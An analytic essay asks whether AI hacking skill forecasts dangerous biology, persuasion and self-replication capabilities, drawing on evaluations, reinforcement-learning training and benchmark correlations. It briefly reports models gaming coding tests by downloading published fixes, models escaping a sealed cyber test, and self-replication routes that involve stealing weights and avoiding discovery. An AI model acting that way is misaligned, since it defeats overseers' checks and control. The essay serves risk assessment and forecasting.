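# Is offensive cyber capability a leading indicator for other dangerous AI capabilities?

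## What it would mean for cyber to be a leading indicator

Offensive cyber capability is an AI model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, on its own or for a user. General-purpose AI models were strong at this by 2026. In April of that year, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could discover unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general release and gave it to roughly fifty organisations so that they could repair their systems first, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. Some analysts took the episode as a sign of what other fields should expect. For example, *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, predicts that biology will follow cyber.

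If that is right, hacking scores would also give early warning of dangerous capabilities in biology, and perhaps in persuasion and self-copying. Economists call a measure a leading indicator if it moves before another measure, by a fairly stable interval, and helps to predict it. AI developers use the term more loosely. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, applies it to anything that can provide early warning of an emerging capability. This is a much weaker requirement than the economists', because early signs are easy to find after the fact.

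### The four capabilities

The European Union's code of practice has a similar list of dangers. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires developers to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

Offensive cyber capability is a bundle of skills. *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, divides it into scouting a target, writing malicious software, using attack tools, staying hidden, and getting in through a flaw in code or by tricking an employee. Testers measure these skills with hacking challenges of rising difficulty and with simulated networks, or "cyber ranges", where a model must chain many steps into one attack. The ranges in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*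 require a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

Dangerous biological capability means the ability to help people identify, design, obtain or modify pathogens or toxins that could cause mass harm. Researchers test for it with sets of hard questions and with laboratory studies, in which people try to carry out real procedures with a model's help. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of more than thirty advanced models by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes an intermediate test. A model writes a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions), and graders score it out of ten. A score below five means the protocol lacks an essential component. The institute then tried selected protocols in a laboratory to check that the scores were valid.

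Persuasion is the ability to change what people believe or do. To measure it, experimenters ask people their opinion on an issue, let a model argue with them, and ask again. This takes a lot of people. The UK AI Security Institute ran one study with over 76,000 participants.

Autonomous replication means a model copies itself to new computers and keeps itself running without human help. Testers split it into tasks and score each one separately. The UK AI Security Institute built RepliBench, a set of twenty such tasks that includes passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. To replicate in the real world, a model would have to do tasks like these in sequence without anyone noticing, so good scores on the separate tasks are weaker evidence that it could replicate than they seem.

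Some of these four capabilities overlap. Irregular counts phishing as a cyber skill, though a phishing email is also an attempt at persuasion. Replication overlaps with cyber more. A model without legitimate access to its own weights (the files of trained parameters that make it up) could steal them, and it could break into other people's computers to run the copy. Some routes to replication therefore involve hacking, and if cyber capability appears before replication, that might be almost the only reason. Biology has no such link to cyber, because culturing a virus doesn't require breaching a network.

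### How to read the scores

An expert baseline, the score that human specialists get on the same test, is often lower than outsiders would guess. On the UK AI Security Institute's open-ended questions, people with relevant doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry, so a model scoring 45 per cent would have beaten the experts in biology but not in chemistry. For cyber, the institute instead sorts tasks by the experience a person would need, from under a year for an apprentice to ten years or more for an expert. "Expert level" therefore means outscoring specialists on a question set in biology or chemistry, but completing tasks from the hardest tier in cyber. These standards may differ considerably in difficulty, which would make it hard to compare how soon each field reached expert level.

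Time horizon puts difficulty on a common scale of human working time. The method comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, which explains it in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and times them. For each model it then fits a curve that gives the chance of success on a task from the time *t* that a human needs:

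p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The number *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is one half. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore has, on average, an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours, though it may solve some such tasks every time and others never.

People often misread this measure as how long a model can work by itself, but models usually finish the tasks much faster than the humans did. One of the method's main developers complained in a note for METR (2026) that many readers overstate its precision. The choice of tasks matters even more for a comparison across fields. Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. A horizon measured in cyber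 therefore cannot simply be applied to laboratory work in virology.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with their other resources, such as the internet. In the usual experiment, researchers give one group a model and another group only a search engine, then compare how well they do. Uplift comes up mostly in discussions of biology, where a human has to do the physical work, but researchers also measure it in cyber, for example in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Uplift differs from a benchmark score because a model can answer every question about a procedure correctly and still be of little use to a novice who does not know what to ask.

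A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. METR has warned since May 2026 that its measurements above sixteen hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Irregular's *FrontierCyber* gives the saturation of many established hacking benchmarks as a reason to build a harder one. When tests saturate at different times, one capability can appear to lead another even if it doesn't. For example, if cyber and biology improve in step but the biology test saturates a year earlier, biology scores will level off while cyber scores keep rising.

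### What "first" can mean

The claim that cyber came first could mean at least three things. One is that models matched human experts on tests of hacking before they matched them on tests of anything else on the list. This is the easiest version to check, although the bar for matching experts differs between tests.

Cyber could also lead in company decisions. Large developers define capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards, and cyber might have crossed its threshold before other capabilities crossed theirs. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and cybersecurity is one of the four core risk domains in its framework, as Irregular's *Offense at Scale* notes. But each company sets its own thresholds. It may set some lower than others, or act early where it fears the worst outcome, so the order in which thresholds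 are crossed reflects the company's caution as well as its models' abilities.

The last is about harm in the world. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an attacker climbing towards a harmful outcome on a ladder of money, expertise, materials and access. AI adds rungs, but how many are still missing depends on the field and the attacker. Propaganda needs an audience and a pathogen needs materials and a laboratory, while an intrusion can be carried out entirely online. On this view, an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it significantly weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm.

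These orders can differ. A model could outscore virologists for years without anyone being harmed, while a mediocre hacking model could do damage long before it matched an expert, because the internet is full of badly defended machines and a model can try thousands of them. SecureBio's argument uses these senses slightly inconsistently. Its claim about cyber concerns dangerous operational capability, but the trend it shows for biology comes from an index it compiles from benchmark scores, and it stresses in the same article that real biological harm requires physical execution.

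### Permits and houses

Building permits are a clear example of a leading indicator. In nearly all of the United States, a builder needs a permit to put up a house, so a rise in permits normally comes before a rise in finished houses. The National Association of Home Builders' *Single-Family Home Construction Time Declines in 2025* (2026) reports that the gap averaged 8.8 months for single-family homes in 2025, with 1.4 months from permit to the start of work and 7.4 more to completion.

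Even this indicator is imperfect. The gap was 1.6 months shorter in 2015, and in 2025 it ranged from 7.6 months in the South Atlantic states to 13.5 in New England. The Census Bureau's *New Residential Construction Data Relationships between Permits, Starts, and Completions* explains that some permits never turn into houses because builders abandon or redesign projects, or because permit offices file a renovation as a new home. Permits are still useful because everyone understands why they come first: getting one is a step in building a house.

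A coincident indicator moves at the same time as another measure because both have the same cause. The *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook* from the Conference Board, which publishes the main American indexes of such indicators, lists employment and production as coincident indicators and housing permits as a leading indicator. If employment rose last month, production has probably risen already, since both follow the state of the economy, so the employment figure gives no advance notice of higher production.

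For cyber to belong with the permits, it would have to meet three conditions.

To be a leading indicator, cyber capability has to advance before other dangerous capabilities do. Checking this requires dated milestones of comparable difficulty in each field, and those dates are uncertain. METR does not test every model and sometimes publishes long after it starts a measurement. The date of a milestone also depends on how much computation a tester allows, because a larger allowance can let an earlier model reach it. When the UK AI Security Institute set Mythos to attack its simulated networks, it capped the model at 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and it expects that a higher cap would have improved performance.

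The lag also has to be fairly stable, or we can't estimate when the other capabilities will arrive. Economists accept a lot of variation in the lag. The Conference Board's composite leading index has turned down anywhere from eight to twenty months before the economy did, and The Conference Board concedes that no single series is an ideal indicator. False alarms are also common. An old rule of thumb that three monthly declines in a row signal a recession was wrong in 1966, 1978, 1987 and 1995. Waiting for a fourth month removes two of those errors but makes the signals before real recessions less clear.

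But economists could learn all this because recessions recur, whereas a model becomes dangerous in biology for the first time only once. A single jump in cyber followed by a single jump in biology would give only one interval, which cannot show whether the lag is stable. We can instead compare many smaller milestones, matching novice-level cyber with novice-level biology and expert-level with expert-level, to see whether the gaps are similar.

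The remaining condition is the hardest: cyber has to add information beyond general AI progress. Write B for biological capability at some later date, G for general capability today and C for cyber capability today. A forecaster could then estimate

B(later) = a + b·G(today) + c·C(today) + error

and ask whether *c* differs from zero. If it does not, anyone who already knows G can ignore C.

It is possible to pass the first two conditions and fail this one. Some trees flower in March and others in May, in the same order every year, and both respond to the warmth of the spring. The early tree is a perfectly regular forerunner of the late one. A gardener with good temperature records still learns almost nothing from it. (A gardener without a thermometer learns quite a lot, so cyber might earn a place as a stand-in if general progress proved hard to measure. That would be a humbler role than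 the one its advocates have in mind.)

### The hypothesis and its rival

The strongest case for cyber as a leading indicator is roughly as follows. Models improve at reasoning, planning and using tools over long tasks. These skills produce dangerous results soonest where a model can act directly and a program can check whether the action worked, and hacking meets those conditions better than anything else on the list. The same skills then produce dangerous results in other fields, after a delay that depends on how slow the feedback is and how much physical work remains. Those features of a field change slowly, so the delay should be fairly steady. A sudden leap in cyber should therefore come before a leap in biology, even when broad measures of AI progress look ordinary. This last prediction distinguishes the hypothesis from the observation that models are getting better at everything.

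People often make a weaker claim alongside this one. Just Security also calls Mythos a harbinger, but mainly of dilemmas for companies and governments, whose handling of this model will set a precedent for the next dangerous one. That can be true even if hacking scores predict nothing about biological capabilities.

The main rival explanation is that cyber is only the most visible result of general progress. A break-in damages a system and often makes the news, while outsiders wouldn't notice if a model gave better advice on a failed laboratory experiment. AI capability in biology may have improved over the same months as cyber, or earlier, and cyber could appear to lead only because it gets public attention sooner.

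Two pieces of evidence favour this reading. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train Mythos on security tasks, and that its hacking skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. Irregular, which has good reason to treat cyber as a distinct subject, grants that coding skill and cyber skill in AI systems are probably highly correlated. Neither point is decisive, since the hypothesis also assumes a common root, but both make the third condition harder to meet. If coding and reasoning scores would have predicted the hacking skill, they may predict biology skill just as well, without any need for cyber scores.

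The two accounts make different predictions when a model is much better at hacking than its general ability would suggest. If cyber is a true leading indicator, later models should be unusually strong in biology after the expected delay. If the rival account is right, they should be only as strong in biology as general progress would predict, regardless of the earlier model's extra hacking skill.

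CSIS expects most capabilities to emerge less dramatically and less evenly than cyber did, because cyber operations take place entirely online and AI training favours skills that are easy to validate. If so, cyber could be ahead for reasons that go beyond general progress and do not apply to biology or persuasion. Dangerous capabilities in those areas might then not follow cyber at any predictable interval.

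## Why cyber skill might develop first

The usual explanation for an early lead in cyber is that a program can check whether an attack worked. Developers now use such checks to train models. Once a model has learned to predict text, they give it tasks, score its attempts with a program that checks whether it did the task, and adjust it towards whatever scored well. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as fields where it works. Hacking also suits the method, since much of it consists of running code against other code.

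### How the training works

Suppose a model has to find an input that triggers a known bug in a program. It makes eight separate attempts, which differ because a model picks its words partly at random. A checker runs each attempt and awards 1 if the bug appears and 0 if it doesn't. If two attempts succeed, the mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. Each attempt then receives an "advantage":

advantage = reward − mean reward of the group

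The two successes get 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and the six failures get 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The training program adjusts the model's parameters so that the words in the successful attempts become a little more likely and the words in the failures a little less likely. Nobody has to show the model how to find the bug, and over thousands of tasks it can pick up methods that no human demonstrated.

If all eight attempts fail, however, the mean is zero, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a critical weakness of the method. The same thing happens when all eight succeed. For a task that the model solves with probability *q*, the chance that a group of *G* attempts teaches nothing is

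q^G + (1 − q)^G

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) calculate in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* that the chance that all eight attempts at a task fail is 43 per cent when the model succeeds one time in ten, and 66 per cent when it succeeds one time in twenty. At one success in a hundred, it is 92 per cent. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, makes sixteen attempts per task in the training run that *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes, which would lower the first two figures to 19 and 44 per cent.

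This kind of training requires both a way to check results and a model that already succeeds now and then. If a model never produces a working attack on a well-defended browser, even a perfect checker can't help it learn to.

Developers can get around this by giving partial credit. Mehta and colleagues give a coding attempt a reward of 0.25 if it meets three of twelve requirements, so failed attempts can earn different rewards. Hacking similarly divides into stages. *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* (Brumley, 2026) describes a test with sixteen steps, from triggering a flaw to taking full control of a program. The models Gemini and Kimi triggered roughly half of the 41 flaws in the test but never reached full control. They would have learned a lot from rewards for the earlier steps but nothing from a reward for full control alone.

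Automatic checks also help developers who use them only to select good examples for a model to imitate. In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had one model attempt security tasks, then trained a second model to copy the attempts that passed an automatic check. The second model's score on a test of reproducing real software flaws rose from 29.6 to 58.1 per cent without any reinforcement learning. The first model scored 43.3 per cent.

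### How good the checks on hacking are

OSS-Fuzz, a public bug-finding project, has recorded tens of thousands of confirmed flaws in open-source software. Xiaomi turns them into exercises in which its model must trigger one particular bug. The model learns from the result of checking whether it succeeded, so the check must be "accurate, deterministic, and cheap", according to *MiMo-V2.6*.

Building an accurate checker takes some work. A large program can crash in dozens of ways, so a checker that accepts any crash rewards the model for repeatedly finding the easiest one. Yang and colleagues accept an input only if it crashes the vulnerable version of a program and leaves the repaired version running. Xiaomi rejects this method because an incomplete repair makes correct answers look wrong. It instead compares the type and location of the crash with the original bug report. But a checker built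 around one known bug cannot confirm a real flaw that nobody knew about. Such flaws are common. Brumley, whose team won a hacking contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, says half of the contest's hand-made challenges contained some.

Another common check is a "flag", a secret string that testers plant where only a successful intruder could read it. Dolan-Gavitt (2025), in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, recommends using ordinary code to confirm each reported flaw, because models that judge their own findings report far too many flaws that don't exist. A flag doesn't show how the model got it. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) warns that developers train on attempts that captured the flag without examining the steps the model took, so a model could learn a shortcut instead of a skill.

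Hacking is checkable partly because security experts have made it so, and there is now a market for their work. Brumley's company, Bugcrowd, supplies some AI developers with up to 10,000 training environments a month, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Bugcrowd's platform offers hundreds of thousands. If someone spent as much on checks for biology, part of cyber's advantage might disappear.

### Feedback in the four domains

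The table gives a rough comparison of what it takes to find out whether an attempt succeeded.

| | Working exploit | Laboratory result | Changed opinion | Running copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Seconds to minutes | Days to weeks | Minutes to ask, weeks to see whether it lasts | Minutes to see it start, weeks to see it survive |
| Cost per attempt | Computing time | Materials, equipment and staff | A person's time | Computing time and servers |
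| Ambiguity | Low for a known bug | High, since bad technique can look like a bad idea | High, since people and question wording vary | Low for starting, high for surviving opposition |
| Danger of the check | Low while the test stays sealed | High with pathogens | Some, since the test influences real people | High if the copy gets out |

Each step of Xiaomi's training uses 1,568 tasks with sixteen attempts each, or about 25,000 attempts. A standard laboratory plate yields 96 results, so a laboratory would have to fill about 260 plates to grade as many. *Toward Controlling Biology with Language* (2026) describes the same problem for living systems in general: every training example requires an experiment. Success can also be rare. CSIS describes researchers who synthesised nearly 300 AI-designed genomes of viruses that infect bacteria and got 16 viable viruses, about one in twenty. At that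 rate, about two-thirds of groups of eight would contain no viable virus and so teach a model nothing, even though somebody would have paid for all eight genomes.

Developers could collect more graded attempts at persuasion than one might expect. If each of the 76,000 participants in the UK AI Security Institute's study counted as one attempt, the study would supply enough for about three training steps at Xiaomi's pace. But developers would have to recruit new people as the model changed, and people the model persuaded may change their minds back within a week.

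The first step of self-replication, getting a copy of the model running on a new server, is almost as easy to check as a cyber task. A program can query the server and find out at once whether the copy is responding. It is much harder to check whether the copy would keep paying its bills and avoid discovery, and nobody can let a model practise on real banks thousands of times. Even sealed cyber tests have failed to contain models, as when OpenAI's models escaped from one in July 2026.

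Within each domain, some tasks are also easier to check automatically than others. In *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab* (2025), a model runs simulated experiments to complete a partial description of a biological system, and a program scores the result. *BioAlchemy* (Hsu, Gökdemir and colleagues, 2026) extracted 345,000 questions with checkable answers from about 78,000 research papers. Reinforcement learning on these questions raised a small model's scores on biology benchmarks by 9.12 per cent. Such questions reward a model for agreeing with published results, whereas in a laboratory someone still has to check the outcome of each experiment, such as whether cells grew. In *LabEvolver* (2026), even simple robotic work, such as pouring liquids and adjusting acidity, gives noisy feedback and raises safety problems.

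Some cyber skills are also hard to test. A staged challenge only requires the model to get in, whereas a real intruder may have to stay unnoticed while people look for it. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, think that realistic tests now need active defenders, which makes the tests much more complex and expensive and makes the results depend on the defenders' skill. If skills are grouped by how hard they are to test, computational biology is closer to breaking into an undefended test machine than to culturing a virus, and stealth may be closer to laboratory work.

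Automation could speed up laboratory work in biology. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum expects that AI agents may increasingly connect biological design tools with automated laboratories and improve their results over repeated rounds. It is less clear that models make good use of small batches of results. In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, Zeng and Luo (2026) replayed 36 recorded protein experiments and gave a model 96 new results in each of six rounds. Repeated feedback brought no detectable gain over a single initial recommendation. In *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026), however, language models chose better genes to test when they could see earlier results, although a system trained for the purpose did better still. The models in both tests read the results rather than training on them, but the tests suggest that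 faster laboratories alone would not make biology as easy to learn as code.

### Other reasons for an early lead

Models read enormous amounts of code before reinforcement learning begins, but good training material in biology is scarcer. Hsu and colleagues found about 53,000 biology questions in the largest comparable dataset, and the topics in such datasets matched current research poorly. A model that starts with more knowledge succeeds more often on its first attempts, so it learns more from the training that follows.

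There is also more money in coding than in cyber. Coding made up 68 per cent of the tasks in Xiaomi's training run and cyber only 4 per cent, although *MiMo-V2.6* calls cyber well suited to the method. Models may get better at hacking because they are trained to do the coding that software companies pay for. Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, gave thirty hacking challenges to Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent. It solved nineteen, about as many as the agents they had designed for hacking. This was a small test of how to build agents rather than how to train models, but it fits the idea that a developer could produce a model that is good at hacking without intending to.

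Finally, hacking needs no physical work, but this explains early harm better than early test scores. A model doesn't need a laboratory to answer virology test questions either.

These reasons are hard to separate because code is plentiful, profitable and easy to check, but they imply different futures. If scarce data is holding biology back, the gap should narrow as researchers publish more collections like *BioAlchemy*. If weak demand is the main reason, biology could catch up quickly once drug companies start paying for training tasks. Biology would still require physical work in either case.

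### Training without an exact check

A lead that depends on exact checks might not last if developers could train just as well without them, which they are trying to do. One substitute is a rubric, a list of specific requirements that a grader ticks off. For office tasks, *MiMo-V2.6* uses ordinary code to check things like database entries and a model to grade the open-ended parts. For visual design, a model compares the attempts and picks the stronger ones. Scores on the company's own visual coding test rose during training, as did coding scores.

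Another substitute is a model that predicts how an expensive experiment would turn out. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) deals with a problem much like biology's, because the only real way to check an idea for improving a language model is to train one. It rewards ideas for their predicted gains, using a predictor that draws on records of real experiments. Laboratories also have archives of past results, so a similar predictor might work in biology. It would be most reliable for experiments that resemble those in the archive, which is a serious limit when the aim is to discover something new. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* points out that experts eventually can't supply the right answers, and proposes having models predict the outcome of original experiments, which somebody then has to run.

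Model judges are also less dependable than programs. Xiaomi found that a judge could give different verdicts on the same exploit. The handbook mentioned earlier presents freedom from such errors as the main advantage of verifiable rewards. However, models game exact checks too. In early experiments, Xiaomi's models passed coding tests by downloading the published fix instead of working it out, and the company had to search its training environments for loopholes over several rounds. The handbook is therefore too optimistic when it says that verifiable rewards remove the problem of models gaming a flawed judge.

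Persuasion may be the exception, because its target is a human reaction. Developers already train "reward models" to predict which answers people prefer. A similar model could predict changes of opinion, though noise in the survey data behind it would make its predictions less reliable.

### How far the training carries over

Even if biology offers poor feedback for training, a model's skill in biology could improve through training in fields with good feedback. Several recent experiments test how far such gains carry over to other fields.

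Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI, a company that sells training data, trained a model on 1,700 coding tasks and tested it on six other coding benchmarks. Its scores rose on all six, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. Before training, the typical failed attempt on one benchmark already passed 86 per cent of the required tests. Afterwards, the model was better at covering the whole specification, checking its own work and not breaking things that already worked. They conclude that the model learned how to finish work but gained little new knowledge of programming. They also mention earlier work at the company in which training on office tasks, with no software engineering, raised a coding score from 20.5 to 26.3 per cent. Such careful working habits would probably help a model with a long computational biology project, but wouldn't enable it to identify which reagent had gone bad.

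*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports more uneven transfer between four kinds of task, including mathematics, code and database queries. Training on one kind improved results on another in nine of the twelve pairings. Training on mathematics helped with all the other tasks, while training on database queries made results in mathematics slightly worse. The benefits therefore depend on which checkable task a model practises, and training on hacking may not help with other tasks as widely as training on mathematics does.

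The most careful of these experiments compares checkable training with its main alternative. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy practised mathematics with an automatic checker, and another practised open-ended conversation with a reward model. They then tested both copies on mathematics, code and conversation:

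| Test | Before training | Mathematics with a checker | Conversation with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Code (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics also improved conversation, but by a little under half as much as training on conversation did. The copy trained on conversation did almost as well at mathematics and code without ever seeing a correct answer, which counts against the view that exact checks give coding and hacking their lead. If persuasion is more like open-ended conversation than like mathematics, these results are also a reason to expect hacking scores to predict persuasion poorly. However, the models were small, and none of the tests involved long tasks with tools, which are where hacking skill comes from.

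Part of the gain in such experiments may not be new skill. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model's score on a standard mathematics test rose from 13 to 55 per cent after it imitated worked examples, partly because it had learned to put its answers in the expected format. Reinforcement then raised the score to 65 per cent. Some researchers also argue that reinforcement mostly teaches a model to choose solutions it could already produce occasionally. Yin and colleagues found improvement even when each model had 32 tries at a problem, which counts against the strongest version of this argument, though the untrained model might catch up with more tries. This matters for biology because, if reinforcement mainly brings out what a model already has, practice at hacking could bring out better planning but would not supply knowledge of virology.

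### Explaining the lead and using it

None of these experiments trained a model on hacking and then tested it on biology, so the inference from one to the other rests on which explanation of the lead is right. It helps to split cyber skill into two parts:

C = k·G + S

Here G is general capability, as in the earlier forecasting equation, *k* is how strongly cyber skill depends on it, and S is a model's cyber skill beyond what its general capability would predict. A forecaster who already knows G learns only S from a cyber score, so the score helps them predict biology capability only if S does.

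If cyber's lead comes from things peculiar to cyber, such as the bug records and the thousands of training environments, then the lead is real but gives no reason to expect biology to follow. A model that practices with a crash detector doesn't learn from it how to rescue a failed cell culture. The lead is therefore a weaker warning about other capabilities the more of it this cyber-specific feedback explains.

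If practice on checkable tasks improves reasoning and planning in general, a rise in hacking skill would be some evidence of greater capability in biology. But general capability (G) would rise too, as would scores in coding and mathematics. Cyber would then be a coincident indicator, and forecasters would have no particular reason to watch it over the others.

The dilemma can be avoided if hacking tests detect a general improvement that the usual measures of G miss, as they might. A plausible example is the ability to keep a plan together over a 32-step attack, which an index made up mostly of short questions would hardly register. S would then contain some general progress, and biology tasks that need long plans should benefit later. Cyber can be a leading indicator in the strict sense only if something like this is true.

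The explanations lead to different predictions. If cyber skill develops first because programs can easily check the results, other skills should advance in order of how easily a program can check them, whichever domain they belong to. Computational biology would stay fairly close to cyber, while stealth in hacking would lag behind, as would laboratory work. A developer that bought more hacking environments would improve its model's hacking but little else. The delay before biology caught up could also vary, depending on when somebody decided to pay for better checks.

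If general improvement is causing the gains in cyber, the same models should also advance in biology, including on tasks that no program can grade. If hacking tests detect general progress early, the successors of models that are unusually good at hacking should stand out in biology. Researchers could start with the successors of at least two models. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* places Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol far above the earlier trend in cyber, although how Anthropic trained Mythos is in dispute.

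A developer could also test directly whether cyber skill predicts biology skill. It could train one copy of a model only on hacking and another only on mathematics, using the same amount of computation for each, and then give both the same biology tasks. If the hacking copy did no better than the mathematics copy, its extra cyber skill would be a poor guide to its biology skill.

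## How closely capability scores move together

Nobody seems to have published the experiment just described, but thousands of test scores exist for models trained in the ordinary way. Researchers have studied quite thoroughly how scores on ordinary benchmarks correlate, but they have hardly studied how scores on tests of dangerous capabilities do.

### One dominant dimension

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared 15 benchmarks in pairs. For each pair, it ranked the models tested on both and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. This rank correlation is 1 if the order is identical, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as coding and mathematics. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore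 predicts its rank on a benchmark in another category almost as well as on one in the same category.

Epoch's categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so these figures don't directly concern hacking or pathogens. Some pairs of tests had as few as five models in common. With five models, two unrelated tests would show a rank correlation of 0.9 or more about one time in 24, so the medians are more reliable than the figure for any single pair.

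Coding and science are probably the closest ordinary counterparts to cyber and biology. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) compares 34 models from ten developers on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The correlation between the two scores is 0.72, so either one accounts for about half of the variation in the other (0.72² = 0.52). Developers also differ in whether their new models gain more in coding or in science.

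Principal component analysis can show how many separate abilities lie behind the scores, which pairwise figures can't. It finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then another that accounts for as much as possible of what remains, and so on. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half of the variance. All of its weights are positive and most are similar, such as 0.30 for GPQA Diamond and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified, so a model has to do well on nearly every benchmark to score high on it. This component is the general capability factor, G in the earlier equations.

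Epoch found one more component, though it was barely larger than random data would produce. Its largest positive weights are on agentic tasks, such as doing office work in a simulated company (0.42) and operating a computer (0.35). It has negative weights on understanding video (−0.35) and on the hardest tier of a research mathematics test (−0.26). The component is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest all came from OpenAI.

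Both results are somewhat uncertain because Epoch filled many gaps in the dataset with estimates from the five most similar models, which probably makes scores look more alike than they are. The analysis also dates from around the release of Google's Gemini 3, before Mythos. Still, hacking is agentic work, so this component somewhat supports the earlier suggestion that cyber tests capture an ability that most general measures miss.

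### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant dimension. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many abilities that developers must improve separately, but customers want models that can do everything, so developers pay for all of that work at once.

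Suppose a company's new model gains ten points each in coding, biology and law. One better training run may have improved all three, or three teams may each have bought data and training tasks for their own subject. Both would produce the same table of scores, so no statistic calculated from the table can distinguish them. More benchmarks of the same kind wouldn't help, because in both cases a single component would account for most of the variation in scores.

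An outsider could learn more from a benchmark on an unusual skill that nobody had trained for. If scores on it still followed general capability, that would favour the deep explanation. Epoch points out that outsiders don't know what developers put into training, so they can't tell which skills are unusual for a model. It also suspects that benchmarks get attention when the best models do badly on them, which would bias the sample. A developer could run a cleaner test by leaving biology out of one round of training and checking whether biology scores still rose.

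Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic worked hard on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training tasks also fits the contingent world, though that spending could still produce broad gains. In the training experiments in the last section, practice at one kind of task partly carried over to others, which suggests something in between.

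The case for cyber as a leading indicator gains nothing if capability scores depend entirely on one general ability, because any good general test would then give the same warning. It also gains nothing if scores depend entirely on what developers fund, because a high cyber score then shows only that somebody paid for cyber. Cyber could still come first every time if developers always funded it first, but then it would make more sense to watch their budgets.

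### Shared growth

Correlations like Epoch's also have a more mundane cause. Almost every score has risen over time, and any two rising series correlate.

Take two scores that have nothing to do with each other, except that each rises by 10 points with every release. Over six releases, the trend takes the values 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, which have a variance of about 292. Now give each score its own random noise with a standard deviation of 5, and so a variance of 25. The two scores share the trend but not the noise, so their correlation is about

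292 / (292 + 25) = 0.92

The figure depends heavily on how much growth the sample covers:

| Rise per release | Releases | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 3 | 0.73 |
| 10 points | 6 | 0.92 |
| 10 points | 12 | 0.98 |
| 2 points | 6 | 0.32 |

A simple remedy is to correlate the gains from one release to the next instead of the scores themselves. In this example, the gains have an expected correlation of zero.

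Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own data. The models with a METR time horizon range from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart rank in the same order on almost any test. Correlations can nearly disappear when a benchmark covers only recent models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a hard general knowledge test that has scores only for later models. Krakauer takes this as a sign that the two skills are nearly independent, but most recent models also score near the top of HumanEval, which leaves little variation to correlate.

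Krakauer, a complexity scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, also measured how much of the common factor comes from scores rising together over time. Among 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, release date explained 47 to 72 per cent of the variance in each benchmark. He then subtracted a straight-line trend from the scores, which left how far each model scored above or below the level predicted by its release date. The average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the leading component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent.

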